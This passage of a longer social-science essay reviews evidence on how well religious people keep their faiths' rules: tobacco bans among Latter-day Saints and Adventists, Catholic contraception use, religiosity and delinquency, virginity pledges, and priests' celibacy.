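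Fewer than half of the high priests answered the questionnaire, and the church did not allow a reminder, so smokers may have chosen not to answer. Enstrom could test this because the church recorded the deaths of all its high priests in California, about 21,000 men on average, whether or not they had answered. Between 1980 and 1987, these men died of smoking-related cancers at 24% of the rate for white American men of the same ages, and of cancers unrelated to smoking at 69%. Among the men who had answered, the figure for smoking-related cancers was 15%. The questionnaire therefore probably understated smoking among high priests, but only slightly.

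But high priests are not typical members. Since about 1920 the church has required men to give up tobacco before they can be ordained or advance in the priesthood, so a man who smoked would rarely have become a high priest. Missionaries and leaders must also abstain, as must anyone who wants to enter the church's temples, which are open only to devout members. Members who smoke may also stop attending church, which would lower the smoking rate among weekly attenders even if nobody had quit because of the rule.

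Latter-day Saints in Utah also lived longer than their neighbors. Life expectancy was 77.3 years for Latter-day Saint men and 70.0 for other men, and 82.2 years for Latter-day Saint women and 76.4 for other women. Merrill estimates that smoking, which the church forbids, explains only about 1.5 years of the 7.3-year gap among men and 1.2 years of the 5.8-year gap among women.

Most of the remaining advantage also doesn't seem to depend on rules specific to Latter-day Saints. Enstrom found that among white nonsmokers of all religions in Alameda County, California, who went to church every week, men died at 42% of the national rate and women at 61%, compared with 47% and 66% for the high priests and their wives. *Lifestyle and reduced mortality among active California Mormons, 1980-2004* (2008), which followed the Latter-day Saints for a further 17 years, found similarly low death rates in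 a national sample of married, educated churchgoers who had never smoked. Such people may live longer because they have more friends, or because people in poor health are less able to attend church. A long life is therefore weak evidence that someone kept a particular rule, much weaker than low rates of smoking-related cancer.

### A ban and a recommendation

The Adventist church has a strict rule against tobacco and alcohol and a gentler one against meat, so we can compare how well members keep each. The Adventist Health Study-2 enrolled about 96,000 members in the United States and Canada between 2002 and 2007. According to *Avocado Intake, and Longitudinal Weight and Body Mass Index Changes*, a nutrition paper based on the study, only 1.1% of participants smoked and 6.6% drank alcohol. About 47% rarely or never ate meat other than fish, including 4% who were vegans.

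For comparison, *Vegetarian diets and risk of all-cause mortality in a population-based prospective study* covered 117,673 Americans with an average age of about 65. More than 99% of them ate meat, and of these, 9.3% smoked and 72% drank. Adventists were dozens of times as likely as other Americans to avoid meat. The comparison is rough because the two groups differ in age and in when they took part, but those factors can't explain gaps in behavior this large.

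Even so, about half of the Adventists ate meat, while almost none smoked. Their church forbids smoking but only recommends vegetarianism, so a member who eats chicken has not broken a rule. The recommendation may still influence members who don't fully follow it. *Vegetarian Dietary Patterns and Diet-Related Metabolites Are Associated With Kidney Function* notes that even the nonvegetarian members eat less meat than the general population.

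People describe their diets inaccurately, and Adventists may leave out meat they have eaten. Researchers have therefore compared Adventists' questionnaire answers with detailed accounts of what they ate in the past day and with biomarkers, which are chemical traces of food in the body. *The Biology of Veganism* found that the blood of Adventists who said they were vegans differed chemically from that of Adventists who said they ate meat. Such tests can't detect every lapse, but the vegans' blood should not have differed in this way if they had regularly eaten like everyone else.

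Adventists also live longer than other nonsmokers. *Lower rates of cancer and all-cause mortality in an Adventist cohort* (Fraser, Cosgrove and colleagues, 2020) compared them with nonsmokers in national surveys, adjusting for age, sex, race, education and past smoking. The Adventists' death rate was about two thirds of the others' at age 65 and a little over three quarters at 85. Diet may explain some of the difference, but people who volunteer for a long health study tend to look after themselves, and Adventists may have benefited from the same social ties as other churchgoers.

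Church membership itself may lower mortality, at least for men. Among 29,871 Seventh-day Adventists in California followed for 12 years, men who had joined the church earlier and belonged longer had lower mortality (*A cohort study found that earlier and longer Seventh-day Adventist church membership*). If the church merely attracted healthy adults, the date when they joined should have made little difference. But men who joined as children usually had Adventist parents, and may have inherited good health or habits from them.

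*Religiosity and Attitudes towards Health, Disease, Death and the Use of Stimulants* asked 171 Jehovah's Witnesses about their smoking and drinking before and after they joined. The Witnesses forbid smoking and can expel members who do it, but they allow moderate drinking and condemn only excess. This small study therefore compares a precise rule with a vague one among the same people.

| Habit | Before joining | Since joining |
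|---|---|---|
| Smoked cigarettes | 31% | 9% |
| Abused alcohol | 30% | 26% |

At least 37 of the 53 former smokers said they had not smoked at all since joining. Giving up tobacco is hard, so this would be a sacrifice. Admissions of alcohol abuse, by contrast, were nearly as common after joining as before. This may be because a ban on smoking is clear, while each drinker has to decide how much is too much. A devout Witness might also count as abuse an amount of drinking he once thought normal, so his drinking could have fallen without his answer changing. And people who could not stop smoking may never have joined, or may no longer have been members when researchers asked.

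### A rule that most Catholics reject

The Catholic ban on artificial contraception is at least as clear as the ban on smoking. In 1968 Pope Paul VI wrote in *Humanae Vitae*, a letter to the whole church, that any act specifically intended to prevent procreation was "absolutely excluded". Couples who want to avoid a pregnancy may use natural family planning, which means abstaining from sex on the woman's fertile days.

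Almost all Catholic women in the United States have used a contraceptive method other than natural family planning. In *People of All Religions Use Birth Control and Have Abortions*, Jones reports that 99.0% of Catholic women aged 15 to 44 had done so, compared with 99.6% of women with no religion. Jones works for the Guttmacher Institute, a research organization that supports access to contraception, but her data come from a federal government survey covering 2015 to 2017.

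Whether a woman has ever used contraception is a crude measure of how she lives. It counts a woman who relied on a condom once at 19, even if she has followed the church's teaching since she married. *Guttmacher Statistic on Catholic Women's Contraceptive Use* gives a more useful figure, current use among women who were sexually active, able to conceive and not trying to get pregnant. Of the Catholics among them, 87% were using a method the church forbids, 2% were using natural family planning and 11% were using nothing. Among all such women, 88% were using a method other than natural family planning.

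Even this figure leaves out some of the most obedient Catholics, because a woman who accepts every pregnancy is excluded for much of the time she spends pregnant or recovering from childbirth, which can be many years. But there would have to be a great many such women to change the conclusion. In Jones's more recent data, a quarter of Catholic women at risk of an unintended pregnancy relied on sterilization, which is usually planned and permanent and so is harder to explain as a moment of weakness than using a condom.

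Catholics who go to Mass more often follow the Church's teaching on contraception a little more closely. Ryan Burge, writing for Religion News Service, found that 55% of weekly attenders had used the contraceptive pill, compared with about three quarters of those who went less than monthly. But 89% of weekly attenders had used condoms, compared with 88% of Catholics who never went to Mass. Only 27% of weekly attenders had ever tried the rhythm method, a form of natural family planning. In a 2017 survey of Catholic women, reported by America Magazine, 33% of weekly attenders had ever used natural family planning, compared with 22% of the women overall.

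Most of these Catholics do not seem to believe in the rule they are breaking. In Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. Catholics Say They Want the Church To Be 'More Inclusive'* (2025), 84% of American Catholics said the church should allow birth control, including 72% of those who said they attended Mass weekly and 90% of the rest. Catholic News Agency (2024) describes a Pew survey in which most Catholics in all seven countries studied took the same position, including 86% of those in Argentina.

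A woman who thinks her church's ban on contraception is mistaken and takes the pill is acting on her beliefs. Her behavior is evidence that the church has no authority over this part of her life, but it doesn't show that her own religious goals have no effect on her. A woman who uses contraception even though she thinks it is sinful is acting against a goal she accepts.

The surveys suggest that some women and men have used condoms without wanting the church to allow birth control. If 89% of weekly attenders have used condoms and only 72% want the rule changed, at least 17% must be in this group. This is only a rough estimate, because the two figures come from surveys conducted years apart with people of different ages. Some in this group may also have used condoms before they became devout, or have changed their minds since.

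People may also reject the rule because they have broken it. A couple who decide they can't afford a fourth child may start using contraception and later conclude that the church must be wrong. Theresa Notare, who works on natural family planning for the American bishops, gives another explanation in National Catholic Register's *Why Do So Many Catholics Use Contraception?* She says that after *Humanae Vitae* too many priests stopped talking about birth control, and the surrounding culture filled the gap. On her account, many Catholics never considered the teaching seriously enough to reject it. Surveys that ask only whether the church should allow birth control can't distinguish these Catholics from those who studied the teaching and disagreed.

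### Crime and delinquency

Almost everyone, religious or not, accepts that theft and assault are wrong. In 1969 the sociologists Travis Hirschi and Rodney Stark published "Hellfire and Delinquency", a study of 4,077 young people in Richmond, California. They expected religious teenagers to break the law less often, but found almost no link. The correlation was -0.01, where a negative number means that teenagers who are more religious commit fewer offenses.

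Some later studies also found little or no link between religion and delinquency, while others found a clear one, especially in Latter-day Saint congregations in Utah and Idaho. In 1982 Stark and two colleagues proposed that the findings differed because of where the studies were done. According to their "moral communities" hypothesis, a teenager's religion deters delinquency where most people around him are religious, but has little or no effect in a secular town such as Richmond. If this is right, a devout boy who behaved well in Utah might behave no better than his classmates after moving to California.

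Baier and Wright (2001), in *If You Love Me, Keep My Commandments*, combined 60 studies and concluded that religion deters crime to some extent. They found a significant link more often in studies with large, representative samples, so the link is less likely to be an accident of small studies. They also found it more often for drug use and underage drinking than for crimes such as theft and assault.

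*Religion, Delinquency, and Drug Use* (P. Elizabeth Kelly, Polanin and colleagues, 2015) pooled 62 studies of 193,656 adolescents. The table shows the average correlations.

| Behavior | With importance of religion | With church attendance |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking alcohol | -0.16 | -0.19 |
| Using illegal drugs | -0.19 | -0.22 |
| Other delinquency | -0.19 | -0.18 |

With a correlation of -0.19 between religiousness and delinquency, about 40% of the more religious half of a school's students would be in the more delinquent half, compared with 60% of the less religious half.

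In these averages, religion's link with drinking is no stronger than its link with other delinquency. Many criminologists expected religion to matter most for behavior that churches condemn more strongly than the rest of society does, such as underage drinking, and less for behavior that everyone condemns, such as theft. Results varied enormously between studies, however, so the expected pattern may still hold in some places.

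The correlations are also weak evidence of cause. Kelly and colleagues used simple correlations from a single point in time, without adjusting for family or neighborhood. Religious teenagers tend to be closer to their parents and to have fewer delinquent friends. Religion may have contributed to this, or strict parents may have both taken their children to church and kept them out of trouble. Studies of rainy Sundays and changes in Sunday closing laws can provide better evidence of cause.

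Most of the studies also asked teenagers to report their own offenses, so a wish to look good could produce some of the link, as it could with self-reported generosity. Researchers have no independent check here like the lung cancer records in Utah. Police records don't solve the problem, because they miss most minor offenses and depend partly on whom the police choose to stop.

More recent research from Germany suggests that delinquency may not fall steadily as religiosity rises. *How are religiosity and juvenile delinquency related?* (2026), from KFN, a criminological research institute in Lower Saxony, summarizes an analysis of six surveys of more than 45,000 adolescents between 2013 and 2024. Jan-Philip Steinmann and Miriam Kiene expected delinquency to fall as religiosity rose to a moderate level and then to rise again among the most religious. They concluded that greater religiosity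 does not necessarily go with less delinquency, whether the offenses involved violence, property or drugs.

If moderately religious teenagers commit the fewest offenses and those at both extremes commit more, the falling and rising parts of the curve can partly cancel out and leave a correlation near zero. The German result counts against the view that religion is a governing goal, which predicts that conduct keeps improving as commitment grows. But highly religious teenagers in Germany may differ from the rest in income, family background or the discrimination they face, and any of these could affect how often they offend. The result also needs testing in countries where strong religious commitment is more common.

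### What the well-kept rules have in common

The rules differ in how easily other members can notice a breach and in what a breach costs.

| Rule | Can other members notice? | What the church can do | How many keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latter-day Saints: no tobacco | Often, from the smell | Refuse entry to the temple and advancement in the priesthood | About 93% in Utah, and over 99% of weekly attenders |
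| Adventists: no tobacco | Often, from the smell | Discipline the member | About 99% of study members |
| Adventists: vegetarian diet | At shared meals | Nothing, since it is only advice | About half of study members |
| Catholics: no artificial contraception | Hardly ever | Require confession before Communion, if the member admits it | About 2% of women avoiding pregnancy use the approved method |

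Clear rules seem easier to keep, as the Jehovah's Witnesses' answers about smoking and drinking suggest, but clarity is not enough. The Catholic ban on contraception is clear, and Catholics overwhelmingly ignore it. Compared with the bans on tobacco, it is harder for the church to enforce, it is harder for other members to see who breaks it, and most members disagree with it. Because these differences occur together, the comparison can't show which matters most.

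Believers are probably much more likely to keep a rule they accept. Catholics who attend Mass weekly are more likely than others to support the church's ban on contraception and less likely to have used the pill, although nobody at church can see whether they take it. But that difference is modest, and disagreement with the church on contraception may also lead some Catholics to attend Mass less often. Tobacco is further complicated because people have good non-religious reasons to avoid it. A Latter-day Saint may never smoke because he cares about his health, his standing in the congregation and his relationship with God.

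Fasting in Ramadan could help to separate these influences. The rule is precise, and other Muslims will notice if a man eats lunch in the street, but nobody will know if he eats alone in his kitchen. If he accepts the fast and keeps it there too, fear of the neighbors can't be the reason. A researcher could not take his word that he kept it, any more than for churchgoing, and would need a physical record, such as readings from a glucose sensor worn throughout the month.

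## What happens to teenagers who pledge to abstain from sex?

In 1993 the Southern Baptists, a large American Protestant denomination, started True Love Waits, a campaign that asked teenagers to promise, in public or in writing, not to have sex until they married. Catholic and other Protestant groups soon wrote their own pledges. In *Promising the Future*, Bearman and Brückner (2001) describe stadium rallies, pledge rings, pledge music, online chat rooms and summer camps for pledgers only. They report that over 2.5 million adolescents had pledged since 1993.

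*Patient Teenagers* (Rosenbaum, 2009) reports that 13% of American adolescents in 1995 said they had taken a pledge. The federal government later funded many programs that used pledges. Its spending on abstinence education rose from $73 million in 2001 to $204 million in 2008. It judged programs partly by how many teenagers pledged, regardless of what they did afterwards.

A pledge is a clearer test of commitment than most religious rules because it forbids one act, and keeping it can mean refusing, in private, someone the teenager loves. But teenagers who pledge tend to be devout already, and devout teenagers start having sex later whether or not they pledge. Researchers' main difficulty is separating the effect of the pledge from the effect of the teenagers' religion.

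Most of the evidence comes from the National Longitudinal Study of Adolescent Health, known as Add Health, a federally funded survey. Its researchers drew a national sample of schools and in 1995 interviewed 20,745 students in grades 7 to 12 at home. For sensitive questions, the students listened through earphones and typed their answers into a laptop, so neither the interviewer nor a parent could overhear. The researchers held follow-up interviews in 1996 and in 2001–02, when most participants were 18 to 24. In the 2001–02 round, most participants also gave a urine sample to be tested for sexually transmitted infections. Add Health therefore has data on how religious people were before they pledged, and the urine tests provide some evidence of what happened later that doesn't depend on what participants reported.

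### A delay that depended on classmates

Peter Bearman, a sociologist who helped design Add Health, and Hannah Brückner studied teenagers who had not had sex by the first interview. They used regression, a statistical method for separating the influence of several factors, to adjust for religiosity, family, grades, dating and other influences. Among 5,679 white, Asian and Hispanic teenagers, pledgers began having sex at a rate 34% lower than similar teenagers who had not pledged. If 3% of the non-pledgers who were still virgins had sex for the first time in a given month, about 2% of the pledgers who were still virgins would. Bearman later said in POV's *Interviews* that the delay was about 18 months.

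The delay was clear only between the ages of about 15½ and 17½. Bearman and Brückner found no delay among 997 black teenagers, but they warned against drawing conclusions from this, because so many black participants had already had sex by the first interview that those who remained were unusual.

The delay also depended on the school. In schools where many students had friends and partners elsewhere, a pledge made no difference if only one student took it, and the delay grew as more classmates of the same sex pledged. In schools where students' friendships and romances stayed mostly inside the school, the delay was longest where few others had pledged and disappeared once about 30% had.

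Bearman and Brückner call the pledge movement an "identity movement". They think a pledge changes behavior because it marks a teenager as a member of a distinct group, so it works only if some other teenagers pledge too, and stops working when almost all of them do. If so, the pledge acts more like a local identity than a goal that governs behavior, since a promise made for religious reasons should bind a teenager however many classmates have made it.

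This explanation fits the more open schools better than the closed ones. In closed schools, lone pledgers waited longest even though they had no group to belong to. The 30% limit also rests on only 85 pledgers, from the eight closed schools that reached it.

Bearman and Brückner wrote that "the pledge effect is not a selection effect". They had adjusted for religiosity, but with a scale of only three questions about prayer, attendance and the importance of religion. Two teenagers can give the same answers and still differ in how strongly they want to wait to have sex.

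### Infection rates and the 88% figure

In *After the promise*, Brückner and Bearman (2005) followed the same people into adulthood. They separated 777 consistent pledgers, who never denied a pledge after reporting it, from 1,622 inconsistent pledgers, who reported a pledge in one interview and denied it in a later one.

| | Consistent pledgers | Inconsistent pledgers | Never reported a pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
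| Median age at first sex | 19 | 18 | 17 |
| Had had sex before marriage by the last interview | 61% | 79% | 90% |
| Had sex before marriage, counting only people who had had sex | 88% | 94% | 99% |
| Had chlamydia, gonorrhea or trichomoniasis | 4.6% | 6.4% | 6.9% |

Among people who consistently reported a pledge, 61% had broken it so far, and the share would rise as the unmarried virgins among them grew older. Journalists have often reported a figure of 88%, which leaves out everyone who was still a virgin. By the researchers' estimate, about a quarter of the men who consistently reported a pledge were still virgins at 25, compared with 7% of men who never reported one.

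The infection rates in the table differ by too little to rule out chance. Brückner and Bearman also tested about 3,300 sexually active women for human papillomavirus (HPV), a very common infection that can cause cancer, and found it in about 27% of both consistent pledgers and non-pledgers. They had expected pledgers to have fewer infections, because pledgers started having sex later and had fewer partners (an average of 1.9 for women, compared with 2.7). They suggested that this advantage might not show because pledgers were slightly less likely to have used a condom the first time they had sex (55% of consistent pledgers, compared with 60% of non-pledgers) and were less likely to get tested, which may have let their infections last longer.

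Kirk Johnson and Robert Rector of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that supports abstinence education, used the same survey to dispute this conclusion in *Adolescent Virginity Pledges, Condom Use, and Sexually Transmitted Diseases Among Young Adults* (2005). They objected that Brückner and Bearman had treated a difference that fell just short of statistical significance as no difference. They built four more measures of infection by adding doctors' diagnoses and physical symptoms to the urine tests, and pledgers had significantly fewer infections on all four. Overall, they concluded that pledgers were about 25% less likely to be infected than non-pledgers of the same race, sex and family background.

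Their first objection is fair. The margin of error for consistent pledgers runs from 3.1% to 6.8%, so the group's true infection rate could be close to that of non-pledgers or well under it. But adding diagnoses creates a new problem. Among sexually active women, 30% of non-pledgers had been tested for the three infections in the past year, compared with 18.5% of consistent pledgers, so pledgers would have fewer diagnoses even if they had just as many infections. The 25% also doesn't isolate the effect of the pledge, because people of the same race, sex and family background can differ a great deal in how religious they are.

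The two sides also disagreed about whether pledgers replace vaginal sex with other kinds of sex. Brückner and Bearman found that 13% of consistent pledgers had had oral sex but not vaginal sex, compared with 2% of non-pledgers, and that male pledgers were more likely to have had only anal sex. Johnson and Rector (2005), in *Virginity Pledgers Have Lower STD Rates and Engage in Fewer Risky Sexual Behaviors*, replied that the finding about anal sex concerned 21 people out of 14,116, and that pledgers as a whole were less likely to have oral or anal sex. Their reply is persuasive because many more pledgers than non-pledgers had avoided vaginal sex, so any group limited to people who avoided it will include many pledgers, even if none of them sought a substitute.

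### People who say they never pledged

Many teenagers who report taking a pledge later deny it, which is a problem for all of this research. *Reborn a virgin* (Rosenbaum, 2006) compared teenagers' answers in the first two Add Health interviews. The Guttmacher Institute reports that 1,966 of them said in 1995 that they had taken a pledge. A year later, 53% of pledgers said they never had. Those who had started having sex in the meantime were three times as likely to deny the pledge as those who had not.

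Among teenagers who said in 1995 that they had had sex and then took a pledge, 28% said in 1996 that they had never had sex, according to HealthDay's *Teens Likely to Deny Making Virginity Pledges After Sex*. They were nearly four times as likely as teenagers who had not pledged to take back their earlier answer.

These changes can make pledges look more successful than they are. Suppose 100 teenagers pledge, 60 of them break the pledge, and half of those 60 later deny having made it. A researcher who asks for pledgers a few years later will find 70, of whom 30 broke their promise. The failure rate will appear to be 43% instead of 60%. Brückner and Bearman's consistent pledgers are a group like these 70, so the 61% who had broken their pledge probably understates how often pledges fail.

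Some teenagers who deny having pledged may have forgotten it, for example if they signed a card at a rally with friends. Brückner and Bearman point out that people in long surveys often contradict themselves, and that Add Health participants were even less consistent about whether they had ever smoked. But forgetting alone doesn't explain why teenagers who had started having sex were so much more likely to deny the pledge. Like churchgoers who say they attended services they missed, these teenagers seem to have described a past that fitted how they saw themselves at the time of the interview.

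### Matching pledgers with teenagers like them

Rosenbaum's 2009 study is the most careful attempt to separate the effect of the pledge from that of the religion behind it. Without that separation, a pledge that changes nothing can appear to work. Suppose 40% of a school's devout students and 70% of the others have sex before they leave, whether or not they pledge. If 80 of 100 pledgers are devout, 46 of the 100 have sex. If only 20 of 100 non-pledgers are devout, 64 of the 100 do. The pledge appears to prevent 18 students in every 100 from having sex, but the difference disappears if we compare devout pledgers with devout non-pledgers.

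Regression is meant to solve this problem, but it uses one formula for how religion and other traits affect sexual behavior across the whole sample. Most non-pledgers are much less religious than most pledgers, so the formula depends heavily on people who are not comparable to pledgers. If very strong religious commitment delays sex by more than the formula predicts, the estimated effect of the pledge will include the extra delay.

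Matching avoids much of this by leaving out the non-pledgers who don't resemble any pledger. Rosenbaum did it in six steps.

1. She took 3,440 Add Health participants who in 1995 were at least 15, had never had sex and had never taken a pledge. By 1996, 289 of them said they had pledged.
2. She collected 112 characteristics from the 1995 interviews that might affect both pledging and sex (128 by another count in the same paper). They included prayer, parents' religion, friends' drinking, and hopes and fears about sex.
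3. From these, she estimated each teenager's chance of taking a pledge, known as a propensity score. It averaged 19% for those who later pledged and 7% for the rest.
4. For each pledger, she found the three most similar non-pledgers. They had to match exactly on whether they would feel guilty about having sex and on whether they went to church or a youth group every week. She looked for similar propensity scores too, and for similar religious involvement, parents' religion, views of birth control and physical maturity. One non-pledger could match several pledgers, so she ended up with 645 non-pledgers.
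5. She checked that the two groups were alike. None of 128 comparisons showed a significant difference, although about six should have done so by chance.
6. Only then did she compare what the two groups had done by 2001, five years after the pledge.

She chose the matches before looking at the results, so she could not adjust them to produce a particular outcome. The next table shows how much the matching changed the comparison group. All the answers in it date from 1995, before anyone in the study had pledged.

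| In 1995 | Later pledged | All non-pledgers | Matched non-pledgers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went to church at least weekly | 64% | 36% | 62% |
| Said religion was very important | 63% | 36% | 61% |
| Born-again Christian | 41% | 19% | 39% |
| Would feel guilty about having sex | 64% | 44% | 65% |
| Expected sex to be pleasurable | 27% | 38% | 26% |

Five years later, the pledgers and the teenagers who resembled them had behaved much alike.

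| In 2001 | Pledgers | Matched non-pledgers |
|---|---|---|
| Had had intercourse | 73% | 76% |
| Had had intercourse and were unmarried | 53% | 57% |
| Average number of partners so far | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Had married | 20% | 20% |
| Tested positive for chlamydia | 2.4% | 4.3% |
| Always used a condom in the past year | 24% | 34% |
| Always used some birth control in the past year | 46% | 52% |

Only the differences in condom and birth control use are statistically significant, and those two rows cover only unmarried people who had had sex. Pledgers seem to marry early because of their religious background rather than to keep their promise. In the 2005 study, women who consistently reported a pledge married earlier than other women, but when Rosenbaum compared pledgers with equally religious teenagers, exactly the same share of each group had married.

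Five years after the pledge, 82% of the pledgers denied having made one. Many of them had presumably broken it, but only 73% of pledgers had had intercourse, so at least 9% denied the pledge even though they said they had never had sex. The promise may have mattered so little to them that they forgot it while they were still keeping it.

The pledge could still have prevented sex for a modest number of people. In Rosenbaum's results, pledgers were 3.6 percentage points less likely to have had intercourse, with a margin of error from 9.6 points less likely to 2.4 points more likely. Some of the matched non-pledgers had probably pledged too, since 9% of them reported a pledge in 2001, which would make the groups look more alike. But pledgers have more reason to conceal sex, which would make the pledge look more effective, and the comparison still showed no clear benefit.

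Christianity Today objected that the choice of comparison groups produced the result. First Things' *Religious Teens Differ Little in Sexual Behavior Whether or Not They Take a Pledge* (2009) quotes William McGurn of the Wall Street Journal, who argued that these teenagers are distinguished by a more conservative and religious home, and that both of Rosenbaum's groups differed strikingly from teenagers in general. McGurn is right that they differed, since people in the two matched groups were less likely to have had premarital sex than the general Add Health population. But this supports Rosenbaum's conclusion that the pledge itself did little, because the matched teenagers who never pledged had waited about as long as those who did.

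### A delay among willing teenagers

*Virginity Pledges Among the Willing* (Martino, Elliott and colleagues, 2008), published a few months earlier, reached a more favorable conclusion. It used a separate national telephone survey that first interviewed 12- to 17-year-olds in 2001. Among the virgins, 24% had taken a pledge. The researchers compared pledgers with non-pledgers three years later, using 1,105 people whose sexual history they knew.

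They also calculated propensity scores from 22 characteristics, but used them to weight the non-pledgers instead of picking individual matches. A non-pledger with a 75% chance of pledging counted as three people, and one with a 20% chance counted as a quarter of a person. The weighted group therefore resembled the pledgers in religiosity, parents' supervision, friends' attitudes and the other measured traits.

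Martino and colleagues estimated that 33.6% of the pledgers had started having sex within three years, and that 42.4% would have done so if they had not pledged. Pledgers who had sex were as likely as non-pledgers to use condoms consistently, and pledgers who had not had intercourse were no more likely than similar non-pledgers to have gone further in other sexual activity. Ordinary regression without the weighting gave a gap between pledgers and non-pledgers almost three times as wide, so most of that wider gap came from differences between the teenagers who pledge and those who don't, not from the pledge itself.

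Sanchagrin, Paik and Heimer (2016) suggest in *Broken Promises* that Rosenbaum may have found no delay because she adjusted for many more characteristics than the 22 that Martino and colleagues used. If those 22 missed part of what makes a teenager want to wait, the estimated effect of the pledge would include it. Martino and colleagues also first interviewed pledgers after they had pledged, whereas Rosenbaum had information about hers from beforehand. By 2001, some of the less committed pledgers in the telephone survey had probably stopped saying they had pledged, which would have left a more determined group.

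The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Martino and colleagues followed younger teenagers for a shorter time. A pledge that delays sex from 17 to 18 would show up clearly in their survey, but the difference would have mostly disappeared by the time Rosenbaum's pledgers were in their early twenties. The difference of 8.8 percentage points that Martino and colleagues found also falls within Rosenbaum's margin of error. The evidence is consistent with the pledge modestly delaying sex during the teenage years for people who already want to wait, but it gives little reason to think that the pledge leads many of them to wait until marriage.

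Even this benefit probably depends on teenagers choosing freely to pledge. *Virginity Pledges Work for Some Teens* (2009), a commentary from RAND, the research organization that ran the telephone survey, advises against asking every teenager to pledge. It recommends offering pledges to those who sincerely want one and also teaching them about contraception, since many will need it.

### What happens after a broken pledge

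Researchers disagree about whether pledgers who have sex take more risks. Rosenbaum found that they used condoms less, while Martino and colleagues found no difference. In Bearman and Brückner's first study, the odds of using contraception at first intercourse were about a third lower for pledgers than for other teenagers. Carrying a condom means admitting that they might break the pledge, so teenagers who sincerely intend to wait may be the least prepared if they do have sex.

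Some programs also taught teenagers to distrust contraception. Rosenbaum cites a 2004 congressional review that found incorrect information in 11 of 13 federally funded abstinence programs, mostly about condoms and birth control. The pledgers and matched non-pledgers in her study had held similar views of birth control before the pledge, so earlier attitudes are unlikely to explain why their use of it later differed.

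Sanchagrin and colleagues studied the health consequences for women of breaking an abstinence pledge. They expected pledge breakers to keep some habits of abstinence, such as not planning for contraception. The Journalist's Resource article *Do abstinence pledges prevent teen pregnancy, sexually transmitted diseases* reports that about 27% of both pledge breakers and sexually active non-pledgers had HPV, even though pledge breakers tended to have fewer partners, which should have lowered their risk. Among women with six to ten partners, 51% of pledge breakers had HPV, compared with a third of non-pledgers.

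Within six years of first having sex outside marriage, about 30% of pledge breakers had become pregnant, compared with 18% of non-pledgers. Johnson and Rector say that pledgers are less likely to have a teenage pregnancy, but they included pledgers who never had sex, and Sanchagrin and colleagues left them out. Pledgers as a group could have fewer pregnancies even if those who break the pledge have more.

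Less use of contraception would explain both the infections and the pregnancies, but Sanchagrin and colleagues did not measure contraceptive use directly. Pledge breakers may also differ from other women in ways unrelated to the pledge. Some may be more willing to have a child young, for example, and women who oppose abortion may be more likely to report a pregnancy in a survey.

### Attending a church and believing its teaching

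If the pledge adds little, whether pledgers abstain may depend on the strength of their religious commitment. Antoinette Landor and Leslie Gordon Simons tested this in a 2014 study of 1,380 people aged 18 to 24. They distinguished religious participation, such as attending services, from religious commitment, or how much people's faith matters to them. People who took part in religious activities were more likely to sign a pledge, but pledgers with strong religious commitment were more likely to keep it.

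Salon (2014) reports that 65% of the pledge signers in this study had had intercourse and 77% had had oral sex. Most of those who had done either had weaker religious commitment. People who took part in religious life without strong commitment were more sexually active than committed believers.

This fits the idea of religion as a governing goal, since conduct varied with how much people cared about their faith and not just with whether they attended services. But the researchers measured commitment in young adults, many of whom had already had sex. Someone who breaks a pledge at 17 may feel like a hypocrite in church and care less about religion by 21, in which case the broken pledge would be partly responsible for the weak commitment. Rosenbaum's study avoids this problem because she measured religiosity before the pledge. At that point most of her participants were religious, and nearly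 two thirds said they would feel guilty about having sex. Even so, about three quarters of the participants had had intercourse by their early twenties, most of them without being married.

A teenager also gives up almost nothing by dropping a pledge. Bearman and Brückner note that pledgers don't have to show their pledge cards to anyone and that organizers keep no formal records, so a pledger who changes his mind can just stop mentioning the pledge. A priest who openly abandoned a promise of lifelong celibacy would have to give up his job, and often his home.

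## Do priests, monks and nuns keep their vows?

Catholic priests make their promises for life, as adults and normally after years in a seminary, whereas a teenager can sign an abstinence pledge in an evening. Diocesan priests, who work under a bishop and mostly run parishes, promise celibacy and obedience but may own a house or have savings. According to The Independent, they make up about two thirds of the world's priests. The rest belong to religious orders such as the Benedictines and Dominicans. Like monks and nuns, they vow poverty, chastity and obedience, so they give up personal property as well as marriage and live where their superiors send them.

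Almost all the research on vows concerns sex, but vows of poverty and obedience can be hard to keep too. *Men Religious Challenged To Be Poor, Chaste, Obedient* (Motta, 1990) describes a meeting of the heads of American men's orders where one speaker said that obedience "collides with many of the values most highly prized by many Americans".

Strictly speaking, celibacy means staying unmarried and continence means abstaining from sex, so a priest with a secret girlfriend is still celibate. Most people, including most researchers, say "celibacy" when they mean continence. The Latin Church, by far the largest branch of Catholicism, requires both of its priests, apart from a few married converts. *Is Homosexuality in the Priesthood Diminishing?* (Regnerus, Vermurlen and Cranney, 2024) quotes the rule, which demands "perfect and perpetual continence for the sake of the kingdom of heaven". Chastity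 is broader, and *Sex and the Clergy* (Catania, 2025) notes that the church asks it of all Christians, married or not.

Few religious commitments require as much sacrifice as this one, and priests have to keep it mostly in private. They also have to keep it for longer than they used to. Greeley notes in *Priests* that priests in Chicago died at an average age of 36 during the priesthood's first hundred years there. Most now live to celebrate 50 years as priests.

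Sexual abstinence is very hard to check. Researchers can't count the priests who abstain the way they count people in church, and a priest who admits a lapse has a lot to lose. Priests are also an unusual group even before they take their vows, since seminaries turn some applicants away and men who badly want a family are less likely to apply.

### Richard Sipe's estimate

In *A Secret World* (1990), Richard Sipe, a former Benedictine monk and priest who became a psychotherapist, estimated that only about half of American priests were sexually abstinent at any one time. This is the figure people quote most often, and it comes from cases he gathered between 1960 and 1985.

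*Only Half of Catholic Priests Are Celibate* (McManus, 2025), a column first published in 2004, wrongly describes Sipe's numbers as actual counts of the sexual practices of 1,500 priests. According to McManus's own breakdown, 497 of the cases were priests in therapy, 512 were priests not in therapy, and 504 came from priests' sexual partners. Sipe told Catholic News Service in 1990 that he had met the second group in workshops and seminars, and that the third included victims of abuse.

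The partners' accounts can't show how common sexually active priests are, because every account involves one. Therapists' records can also mislead, because priests with partners may be more likely to seek counseling. Suppose a country has 10,000 priests, of whom 2,000 have a sexual partner. If 8% of those 2,000 seek counseling, perhaps because they feel guilty, and only 2% of the others do, therapists will see 160 priests from each group. Judging from these patients, they will conclude that half of all priests have a partner, when the true figure is one in five.

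The parts of Sipe's estimate also changed, but the total stayed at about half. The table compares the figures he gave Catholic News Service in 1990 with those McManus quotes from Sipe's later book, *Celibacy in Crisis*.

| Group | 1990 | Later book |
|---|---|---|
| Involved with women | 20%, in one or more relationships | 30%, including "experimentation" |
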